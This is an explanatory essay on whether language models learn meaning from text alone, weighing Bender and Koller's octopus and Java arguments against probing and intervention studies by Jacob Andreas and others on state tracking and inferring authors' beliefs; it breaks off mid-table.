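# Jacob Andreas on whether language models understand meaning

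## The case that text alone cannot teach meaning

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies what language models learn from text. He argues that training on text alone can give a model partial, error-prone representations of the situations a text describes and of the people who wrote it.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of text. At each position, they compare its prediction with the word that actually follows and adjust the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. Given "The capital of France is", a well-trained model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". The model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word and adding it to the end.

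The best-known argument that this procedure cannot teach a system what words mean comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, they argued that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn ...".

### Form, intent and the missing signal

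Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Communicative intent is what a speaker or writer wants to bring about or convey. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window open, and the window is outside language. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between form and communicative intent. In their notation, it is a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

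Listeners first work out the standing meaning of the words, which stays constant across all uses, and then combine it with what they know about the situation and the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person has to work out that it means tucking a hand inside the coat. Grounding means connecting words to perception, action or social interaction outside text, and on this account people rely on it all the time.

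The argument itself is short:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. The text used to train a language model contains only forms.
3. To learn a relation, a learner needs some signal about both sides of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, whatever its design and however much text it gets.

The first step is a fairly natural definition, and the second does little more than describe the training. Most of the dispute is about the third. Bender put it bluntly to TIME, saying that nobody can expect a system to "learn stuff that's not in its training data" and that anyone who does is "expecting magic". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had earlier pointed out that a person who knows no Chinese could not learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese, because every definition leads to more unknown symbols.

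Bender and Koller also cite research suggesting that children don't learn language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. English-learning infants learned Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a live speaker, but not from recordings. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what any possible learner could do, since no child reads billions of words.

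### The octopus and the Java programmer

In the thought experiment that made the paper famous, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the underwater cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is superb at finding statistical patterns and eventually predicts B's replies very accurately. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

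Small talk may go well, because its purpose is mostly social and the replies only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he repeats something B used to say in response to similar-looking messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. This scene is meant to show that an exchange can succeed entirely because of the listener, since A supplies the meaning that O's reply lacks. In the last scene, an angry bear is chasing A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Past replies don't help O here, because he would have to connect words to objects and reason about those objects, and he has never had access to any.

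The claim that O would fail is an intuition, and one might ask whether he would still fail if he had also read every survival manual ever written. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people keep coming up with new things to communicate, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that had picked up from text some regularities about how ropes, weights and bears behave could give new advice without having memorized it. Whether real models do anything like this is an empirical question.

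The Java example removes some of the vagueness, because the meaning of a program in Java, a programming language, can be stated exactly: it is the function from the program's inputs to its outputs. Suppose that developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on the website GitHub, but give it no compiler, no runs and no sample inputs paired with outputs. They then ask it to execute a program. Bender and Koller admit that this test is ridiculous and unfair, and say this is the point, because someone who knows what Java means can run Java code, but the code alone does not show how to run it. In their parallel case for English, a model gets a mass of text and a separate mass of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a certain picture are jumping.

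### Why the output looks meaningful anyway

If models learn only form, their fluency needs explaining. Bender, Gebru and colleagues offered an explanation in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They write that people communicate by relying on common ground they know they share and by modeling each other's states of mind. Readers do something similar with text by strangers. They form a partial picture of who wrote it and what the writer takes for granted, and they use that picture to interpret the words. Readers cannot easily stop doing this when the text has no writer. On this account, the coherence of a model's output is "in the eye of the beholder", and the sense of a mind behind it is an illusion that readers create.

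A stochastic parrot is a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, based on the probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning".

The habit can cause harm. In one of their cases, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, and its readers assumed it was what he meant.

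This is a persuasive account of how readers behave, and it gives a sound reason not to treat fluency as proof of understanding. But it cannot show that understanding is absent, because readers would supply meaning whether or not the model understood. For that, the paper relies on the 2020 argument and goes further. It claims that text from a language model is not grounded in "any model of the world" or any model of the reader's state of mind, and could not be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a claim about what is inside the system, which researchers can check by examining it.

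### What form might reveal indirectly

Critics of the third step reply that learners often discover things they never observe. Someone who sees only a shop's daily umbrella sales can infer that some hidden condition comes and goes, and can learn to predict it. Likewise, what people write depends on how things are and what they want, so the patterns in text contain evidence of both. Bender and Koller partly grant this. They say that what O learns "is a reflection of" the islanders' intents and of the meaning relation, but deny that a reflection is enough to recover the intents or the relation itself.

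The claim that text alone cannot teach meaning has some merit. The person with the sales figures may learn everything about how the hidden condition behaves and still not know that it is rain. O could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, however well he had worked out the role of coconuts in the conversation. Koch is more optimistic even on this point. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of earlier uses. This is how people who never met Napoleon can still refer to him. A model's words might refer too if they stand at the end of such chains, though we would learn little from this about how well the model can reason with them.

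A second reply, about the Java case, is that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" states what value a variable should hold after an assignment, and programmers tend to write assertions that pass. Bender and Koller accept that such lines provide partial grounding, but say that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognize and interpret them. It is not obvious why, since learning which values tend to follow which programs would help a model predict code. Researchers have since trained models on programs to see what the models learn.

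In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the unit-test question mathematically. They imagine a learner with a better resource than a collection of code, an oracle it can query any number of times about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. They then ask whether the learner can represent each expression so that comparing two representations always correctly determines whether the expressions are equal.

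Their first theorem shows that the learner can succeed if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle about each, and represents an expression by the position of the first string equal to it. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value. As in the umbrella case, the learner captures the structure but not the link to the world, because it never needs to find out what the values are.

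The second theorem is negative, and applies when an expression's value can vary with context. An example is a family of small Python-like languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages test whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner queries finitely many values of n and the test comes out true each time. M could then be infinite, or it could be just above the largest n tried. Those two languages disagree for larger n, so no finite set of queries settles which language it is.

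The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The learner must be right in every context and must fix its representation of an expression before it knows the context. Values depend only on the surrounding text, not on the state of the world. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known upper limit, a simple binary search finds all the learner needs in a small number of questions. A learner who could run the programs would be no better off, because finitely many runs that print only the result of the comparison leave M just as open. The theorem therefore shows a limit of finite evidence more than a limit specific to text. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there.

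A year later, a different group with the same first author reached a more hopeful result. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that entailments can be worked out from the probabilities of a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The proof assumes that the writers of the training text are "Gricean", meaning that they follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation by trying to be informative and avoiding wasted words. After saying that all the dogs are asleep, such writers seldom add that some of them are, so the rarity of the pair is evidence about whether the first sentence entails the second.

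*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) applied this kind of test to actual models. It detected entailment well above chance, but with the opposite sign from the one the theory predicts, apparently because real writers repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumes. So the probabilities do contain semantic information, but the proof was wrong about how it gets there. Bender and Koller could accept all of this, since entailment relates sentences to other sentences rather than to anything outside language.

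### A prediction about arithmetic

The 2020 paper made one prediction that others could check. Its authors gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and had it continue the sentence five times. Four continuations gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five) and one gave no number. The authors wrote that arithmetic of this kind was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

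Within months, that turned out to be wrong. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, the natural-language researcher Julian Michael (2020) reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave several of the paper's prompts to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and it got the arithmetic right. In OpenAI's own tests, when the prompt began with solved examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got about four in five three-digit sums right. Bender and Koller might say that solved examples tell the model what the forms stand for, as they say of cues like "tl;dr" that prompt a summary. But they had offered arithmetic as a case where language must connect to an external world, and GPT-3 handled it after learning only to predict the next word in text. Arithmetic is admittedly an easier case than coconuts, because so much of it is already on the page.

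Their main answer is that none of these tests was meant to decide the matter. Michael calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic", and quotes Bender as saying in the conference's online chat that the aim was "to show what is missing" from the octopus's input, not to settle whether he fools A. This fits the paper's argument, which concludes that a form-only system will fail some sufficiently sensitive test but does not specify which. It also makes the thesis very hard to refute. Koller held in the same chat that unrestricted communication would "eventually expose" the learner, but however many tests the learner passes, it could still fail a later one.

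Failed tests have a similar problem, as Michael points out. When researchers asked BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, to complete "A robin is not a ___", its top guesses were "robin" and "bird". These guesses don't necessarily show that BERT hadn't learned the word "not", because it was trained to guess likely words rather than true ones. The two can differ, since people write about black sheep, for example, more often than their numbers would suggest. GPT-2's arithmetic errors are therefore poor evidence for the thesis, and GPT-3's correct answers don't refute it.

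### Where the two authors stand now

Today's leading systems learn from more than text. Developers also train them on images, and then by reinforcement, rewarding outputs that people rate highly or that pass a check. According to The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), next-word prediction is one stage of training, and the parrot label originally described the product of that stage. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings, which is how they defined a language model. They allowed that a learner with pictures, or with records of which utterances succeeded, might learn some meaning. On that point they agreed with "Experience Grounds Language", a 2020 paper that Andreas co-wrote. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, has since made a similar distinction,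 clarifying that "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots.

In mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, language researchers were almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. In Michael and colleagues' survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 51% agreed that it could.

In a lecture on 10 February 2026, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) restated the octopus argument and its conclusion that the learner gets only patterns in form. Under a slide heading that reads "The meaning is not in the text", she gives an example. A wonders aloud about taking an umbrella and asks whether it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B recommends the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." Grammar and vocabulary give a listener only the standing meaning, and the listener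 has to infer the rest by reasoning about the speaker. If anything, Bender's language has hardened since 2020, when she and Koller wrote that models learn a reflection of meaning that is "very useful in applications". At Harvey Mudd College, she told the audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", as The Student Life reported in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. Taken literally, this does not fit a system that adds two-digit numbers without error. She may mean only that nothing in the training aims at truth, which is easier to defend for pure next-word prediction than for models that developers also reward for correct answers.

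Koller (2026) takes a milder tone in *LLMs for language and reasoning*, the abstract of a talk for summer 2026. He grants that large models seem to encode "unprecedented amounts of knowledge about the world", but calls that knowledge faulty and inconsistent. He still holds that the way developers train them "cannot, in principle, lead to human-level language understanding". He keeps the "in principle" from 2020, but his example is now ChatGPT, whose training includes human ratings of its answers. The original argument does not cover such a system, so his conclusion needs a further premise about why those ratings are not enough.

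## Andreas's evidence that models track the situations a text describes

Andreas starts from the fact that a story follows events in some situation, and that what can happen next depends on that situation. Andreas (2024) illustrated this with an old example in a talk, *Language Models as World Models*. Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny tells her not to, because he already has one. The text breaks off after "He will". GPT-3 continued with "get a top", and then had Janet say she would get Jack a top. The continuation stays on topic and picks a plausible next speaker, but it is nonsense that nobody who had kept track of who owned what would write.

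The situation is a hidden variable, like the weather that drives umbrella sales. The story's world passes through a series of states, and the reader sees only descriptions of them. Nonlinguistic rules, such as those of physics and social life, determine which states can follow which. A model that inferred the current state, worked out what could happen next and put that into words would predict text better than one that captured only which words go together. Andreas suggests that this may be the only way to generate text really reliably.

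This is a good reason to expect models to track states to some extent, but it doesn't show that they learn to do so in training. A simpler method might predict nearly as well. Andreas and two colleagues at MIT looked inside two models to find out whether they track states.

### A narrow sense of meaning

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, presented their work as an empirical response to Bender and Koller, but they used "meaning" in a narrower sense taken from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that treats a sentence as an update to what a listener knows. A situation fully specifies the properties and relations of every object. A text is usually compatible with many situations, and the set of all of them is called an information state. A proposition is true in an information state if it holds in all of those situations, false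 if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown.

Suppose a text says that the only thing in a chest is an old key. It follows that the chest contains the key and does not contain an apple, although the sentence does not mention apples. The sentence does not settle whether someone has eaten the apple. After the next sentence, "You pick up the key", you have the key and the chest is empty. No sentence states that the chest is empty, but in a coherent story no one can then take an apple out of it.

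A model could track every object in a story and still carry no information about why anyone was telling it. Tracking the situation would therefore not amount to meaning as Bender and Koller define it, which involves communicative intent. But it would count against the claim in the parrots paper that a model's text is not grounded in any model of the world.

### Reading states out of BART and T5

BART and T5 are small by today's standards, with 139 million and 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their developers damaged passages of ordinary text and trained the models to restore them. In each model, an encoder turns every word of the input into a list of numbers called activations, and a decoder generates text from those activations. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on text from two small worlds.

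An Alchemy text describes the contents of seven beakers of colored liquid, then gives instructions, written by people, to drain, pour or mix. The model has to predict the next instruction. Keeping track of what each beaker holds helps, because people wouldn't normally tell someone to drain an empty one. TextWorld produces simple text-adventure games in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up.

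The researchers then froze the models and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read facts from the activations. To score a proposition such as "the third beaker has 2 red", they ran the sentence through the same encoder and averaged its activations to get a vector p. They then averaged the activations at the words that introduced the third beaker in the original text to get a second vector, v. The score is p · (Wv + b), where the probe learns only the matrix W and the vector b. For each beaker, the probe picks the contents with the highest score. In TextWorld, it classifies each proposition as true, false or unknown.

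These encoders process the whole text together, so a later instruction can change the activations at earlier words. The activations at the words that introduce a beaker can therefore reflect its final contents.

The table gives the percentage of cases where the probe got everything right, first for single beakers or objects (including pairs of objects) and then for the whole state.

| | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, single objects | TextWorld, whole state |
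|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuning only, no earlier training | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained model | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changes | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The 75% for single beakers is much less impressive given that assuming nothing ever changes scores 63%. The untrained model is the fairest comparison, since it shows how much a probe can extract from activations that reflect no learning, and it scores within about ten points of the 75%. The whole-state scores are low, but simple guessing does far worse. Most of the advantage comes from the earlier training on ordinary text. T5 does almost as well on single beakers without fine-tuning, while a model with only fine-tuning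 does no better than assuming that nothing changes.

In Alchemy, the information about a beaker is mainly in that beaker's description, especially at the color word. When the researchers applied the probe to another beaker's description, it barely beat the 32% guess. In TextWorld, reading an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered accuracy by only one to three points. Either the information there is much more spread out, or much of the probe's output is true of these games in general.

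With BART, the probe misjudged 13% of the beakers that no instruction had touched and 45% of those that had changed. Its error rate rose from 11% after one instruction to 33% after four, and it usually erred by predicting that a beaker was empty. A linear probe may also miss some of the information in the model's representations. When the researchers trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state, it got 53.5% of whole Alchemy states right, compared with none when the encoder was untrained. However, a decoder that powerful may be doing some of the reasoning itself.

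### Splicing two documents together

A more general worry is that a probe's results may reflect how the probe was trained. Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model might never use it. The researchers therefore intervened by changing the activations and observing what the model wrote.

Andreas gave a simple example in his slides on the paper *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. Two documents both begin by saying that the first beaker has 2 green, the second has 2 red and the third has 1 green. One document then says to drain 2 from the first beaker, and the other says to drain 2 from the second. As a result, the first beaker is empty and the second is still full in one document, and the reverse is true in the other.

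The researchers took the activations for the first document and replaced the part that described the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second document. No actual text produces this mixture, which Andreas calls a "Franken representation". If the activations encode the current state of each beaker, the decoder should generate instructions as though the first and second beakers were both empty. "Mix the third beaker" would make sense, but not "Mix the first beaker" or "Mix the second beaker".

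With T5, 75.4% of the instructions generated from the mixture made sense in both documents, compared with 37.9% of those generated from the first document alone and 29.1% from the second alone. With BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. This is the best evidence in the paper because it doesn't involve a probe. It shows that the activations at a beaker's description affect what the model later writes about that beaker, though it is less clear what in those activations has this effect.

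### Was the beaker task too easy?

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the Alchemy results. In 62.7% of the cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held liquid ended up empty, often because of an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker", which determines the answer regardless of what the beaker held before. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the starting contents with later changes. The probe was right in 86.8% of the first two kinds of cases and 3.1% of the third.

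They had similar complaints about the other experiments. Some facts in TextWorld never vary (the chest drawer is always in the bedroom), and always giving the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%, not far below the probe's 96.9%. In the intervention, the spliced-in beaker had always just been the target of a "drain" instruction, so the activations for its description may only have reflected the word "drain". Showing that the activations hold a beaker's actual contents would require splicing in a beaker that had ended up with, for example, three units of brown.

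The 3.1% is damaging because it suggests that the linear probe found almost nothing about the colors and amounts that a reader would have to work out. The activations do distinguish fairly well between empty beakers and beakers that still hold their original contents, but this is only crude information about the situation.

In the 2024 talk, Andreas accepted much of this. He agreed that remembering whether each beaker was the object of a word like "empty" can account for most of the probe's success. But he replied that none of the purely syntactic shortcuts his group had tried quite matched the probe, though by his account the margin was small. He took this as "a little bit of evidence" of something more. A shortcut might fall short partly because people write things like "pour the last red beaker into beaker 1", and a reader has to know the current state to tell which beaker that is.

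He also made a larger concession, that the models are probably accumulating, for each object, what the text has said about it and what follows from that. He doubted that anyone could make "a hard cut" between a really good model of syntactic dependencies and a simulator of the underlying world. This view has some merit. One version of dynamic semantics pictures a listener as keeping a file card for each object and writing new facts on it, and the 2021 slides compare language models to such cards. But if there is no sharp line, that also helps critics who say that models learn only patterns in form, because they can count the beaker results as very good patterns in form.

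### Boxes, stories and the role of code

Kim and Schuster built a harder test. Seven boxes hold various objects, and up to twelve operations put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model must then list everything in a given box. Any operation that empties a box names the objects removed, so no single word reveals the answer.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and training mainly on text, mostly repeated the initial description. GPT-3.5 did much better, and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. Unlike GPT-3, it had trained on a lot of computer code and on human feedback. A version trained with the code but without the feedback also beat all the GPT-3 models, which suggests that the code training explains the improvement. Kim and Schuster concluded that training on text alone "does not make this capacity surface". *Code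 Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) tested the explanation more directly by comparing models before and after additional training on code, and supported it.

Training on code may help because a programmer's next line often depends on the current values of variables, so a model that tracks those values can predict the line better. Kim and Schuster also suggest that code may supply some grounding, which would fit Bender and Koller's view better than Andreas's. But T5, which was trained mostly on text, became nearly perfect at the basic boxes task after fine-tuning, while the same architecture starting from random weights almost always answered that the box was empty. So ordinary text had given T5 something useful for the task, even if the ability appeared only after further training.

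More recent work suggests that the boxes were part of the difficulty. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. They checked whether a model gave an object's correct final location a higher probability than a wrong one. People who had 40 seconds to read each story and then chose between answers were right 79.3% of the time. Pythia models, which are not specialized for code, matched human accuracy at 410 million parameters and reached 89.6% at 12 billion. Two models of around 70 billion parameters were almost perfect even on the most complex stories. Replacing the objects with made-up words made little difference, so the models were not just guessing from where such objects usually go.

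This weakens the claim that tracking requires a huge model or a lot of code. But the question is easier, because saying where an object is may only require finding the last sentence that describes moving it, while listing a box's contents requires combining several sentences. The human score also comes from people who read the text once, under time pressure. Kim and Schuster reported having no trouble with their own box task when they could look back at the text.

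### A test with programs

The problem of what a probe learns for itself remained, and Jin and Rinard (2023) devised a control for it in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a model from scratch on 500,000 short programs for a robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Before each program, the text showed five grids as they were before and after the program ran, but never the steps in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

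Jin and Rinard then tried to read the unseen steps from the model's activations as it wrote. They looked for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe scored 63.2%, and a small neural network scored 82.3%.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations contain only a list of the commands so far, which the probe has learned to execute. They changed what the commands mean, so that "turn right", for example, now meant "move forward". They then traced the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new rules should have been about as easy to learn as the old ones. Instead, the linear probe's score fell to 53.1% and the small network's to 76.1%.

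The comparison is not quite even, however, because two marker commands leave the robot's position and direction unchanged under the original rules, while every command turns or moves it under the scrambled rules. This makes the states harder to predict regardless of what the model has learned. A milder version that only swaps left and right avoids this problem, and there the scores fell by 5.9 and 1.7 points. Small drops are expected in this version because the mirrored path is easy to work out from the real one. It is reasonable to conclude that the activations contain some information about the robot's state, and that much of the more powerful probes' accuracy came from their own computation.

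The result is also relevant to Bender and Koller's Java argument. It doesn't meet their original challenge, because the training text included sample inputs and outputs. But the model learned to use those samples by predicting the next symbol, without any developer building in a way to interpret them.

### How models keep track

If models track states, one might expect them to update the state after each event in a text. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested this with a task like the shell game. The model is given a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and must give the resulting order. Many other tracking problems reduce mathematically to the five-object version, which makes it a useful test case. The researchers fine-tuned small models on sequences of 100 rearrangements, then used probes and interventions to compare the models' internal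 workings with several possible procedures.

They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some models learned what the paper calls an associative algorithm. It works because grouping rearrangements doesn't change their combined effect, so a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). The network's first layer combines neighboring rearrangements into pairs, the next combines pairs into fours, and so on. Eight rearrangements need three layers, and 100 need only seven.

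Other models first computed whether the number of two-object swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar grouping to find the correct order among those left. These models tended to do worse on longer sequences. Two models could learn different procedures even when they differed only in the order of their training examples.

In the associative algorithm, the intermediate results describe what a stretch of events would do to any starting arrangement, rather than describing a particular state. This is close to dynamic semantics, where a sentence is an update. But the researchers had trained these models on exactly this task, and they left open whether models handle situations in natural language the same way.

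The evidence from the boxes task seems less favorable. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), by Tang, Zhao and colleagues including Kim and Schuster, examined larger models that read from left to right. The team used probes at the last word of the question, just before the model answers. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code, these probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. The model apparently gathers the relevant facts once it reaches the question, rather than maintaining a picture of all the boxes.

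The model handles removal even more crudely. When it reads "Remove the hat from Box 0", it puts something like a tag on the word "hat", which makes it less likely to name the hat later, whichever box the question is about. This works in the original test because there is never more than one hat. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail if the hat had been in Box 3 all along, so that the instruction changed nothing. In 84% of such cases, CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3. Erasing the tag from the activations made the model name the hat again in about two thirds of those failures.

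This is much closer to a record of which words went with which objects than to a simulation. It does not directly overturn the 2021 finding, because in BART and T5 later instructions can change the activations at earlier words, which is impossible in a model that reads only from left to right. Failure rates also vary between models. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, made the hat mistake in 49% of cases. When one instruction removed an object and a later one put it back, CodeLlama left the object out 62% of the time, compared with 1% for Llama-3.1-70B.

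## Andreas's argument that models infer the beliefs and goals of authors

A model could track beakers and boxes perfectly without inferring communicative intent. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that models can infer some of this intent too, although training gives them no direct evidence of anyone's state of mind.

He makes two claims:

1. While predicting the next word, current models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who produced the text, and of other people mentioned in it.
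2. These representations then affect what the model writes in the same way that a person's intentions affect what that person says.

He calls a predictor of this kind a model of agents. It relates what an agent observes, believes and wants to what the agent says or does.

In one of his examples, a physicist named Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. The model generated text in which Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When Andreas changed the prompt so that Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat instead predicted that the ball would land first, and the text described this prediction as incorrect. The same model produced a contradictory story whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but whose mother always made it for her when she was a child. These samples came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also trained to follow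 instructions, so they illustrate his claims but are weak evidence about training on text alone.

### From beliefs to words

Andreas borrows a standard picture of agents from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D that rank possible future states. Together these lead to intentions, some of which are intentions to communicate. On this picture, a text comes about in three steps:

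1. A writer with some beliefs and desires comes from the population of writers: (B, D) ~ p_agent(·, ·).
2. The writer forms an intention that fits them: I ~ p_intention(· | B, D).
3. The writer puts the intention into words: U ~ p_utterance(· | I).

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", and the bar means "given". The training data contains only the utterances U. Putting the steps together, the probability of an utterance is

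p(U) = Σ p_agent(B, D) · p_intention(I | B, D) · p_utterance(U | I),

where the sum runs over all possible beliefs, desires and intentions. A language model learns a smoothed version of p(U).

Suppose that a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, so most people's views on rutabagas are a poor guide to the next words. The model needs to predict what else a person with this belief would believe. If the model is writing the opening itself, it has no such belief when it starts. But if it happens to choose "sentient" as the next word, everything after that has to fit an author who would have written it.

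One difficulty is that different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same words. A glowing review might come from a happy customer, or from someone who thinks the product is junk but wants the fee for praising it. If the two write identically, no amount of text will show which is which. Andreas acknowledges the general problem, which statisticians call unidentifiability, as one reason models may fail to learn the right hidden variables.

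### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three types of author to show that a model can infer something about authors without labels. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even where the sets conflict. Each article has a single author, who lists things they believe, and the three types are equally common.

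He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries forward a running summary called its hidden state. Nothing in the data identified the authors. The trained network produced articles in proportions similar to the originals, with 31% fitting an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's initial hidden state to the average from A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

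A calculation that is not in the paper illustrates why 98% is close to the best possible score. Assume that each token is one proposition, that the two sets are equal in size and have nothing in common, and that authors choose uniformly at random from what they believe. Suppose that the first five propositions all come from set A. An A-type author always writes this way, a B-type author never does, and an O-type author does so with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. Since the types are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

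P(A-type | five propositions from A) = 1 / (1 + 1/32) = 32/33, or about 97%.

The best strategy is to guess A-type if all five come from A, B-type if all five come from B, and O-type if they are mixed. This strategy fails only when an O-type author draws all five from one set, which has probability 2/32 = 1/16. A third of authors are O-type, so the error rate is 1/48 and the best possible accuracy is 47/48, or 97.9%.

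The network therefore kept nearly all the information about the author in the text. It is less clear that we should call this information a belief. If set A were about cats and set B about ships, the experiment would run the same way, and we would say the network had learned to recognize topics. The authors' "beliefs" are just lists of sentences they are willing to write. Andreas admits that real beliefs are too complicated to list like this and that real authors write to achieve something.

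### Sentiment in reviews

Andreas's evidence about intentions in real text comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). They trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units came to track whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units.

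The researchers then held the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated reviews. A review generated at the positive extreme praised some "nice fitted pants", while one at the negative extreme complained of a package that arrived blank and had no barcode. The negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, so setting the unit did not fully control sentiment.

This is good evidence that a model trained only on text can find a hidden variable behind that text and use it in writing. But sentiment is about the easiest intention to detect. An earlier classifier that counted short phrases scored 91.9% on the same film reviews, although it learned from labeled examples. Radford and colleagues also describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which sounds more like a measure of the last few sentences than of what the author meant to convey. The unit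 would presumably also take the same value for the happy customer and the paid one.

To argue that models infer beliefs, Andreas relies on the beaker and text-adventure experiments he ran with Li and Nye. Apart from the doubts about how much the models tracked, these experiments have the problem that nobody in the texts is wrong, so a representation of what someone believes would look just like a representation of the facts. Telling them apart requires an agent who is mistaken, like Pat.

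### The professor and the conspiracy theorist

The evidence about desires comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans found that larger models were generally less truthful, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write. They also put different text before the questions. One version introduced a Professor Smith, who was instructed to research each answer carefully and avoid common myths. Another gave sample answers from a conspiracy theorist.

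Andreas reports that answers were truthful about 38% of the time by default, 58% with the professor prompt and under 20% with the conspiracy theorist prompt. He concludes that a model can represent an author's goal of telling the truth and act on it. For the largest GPT-3, the only model that received the special prompts, the original paper gives a default of 20.4% rather than 38%.

| Text before the question | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
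|---|---|---|
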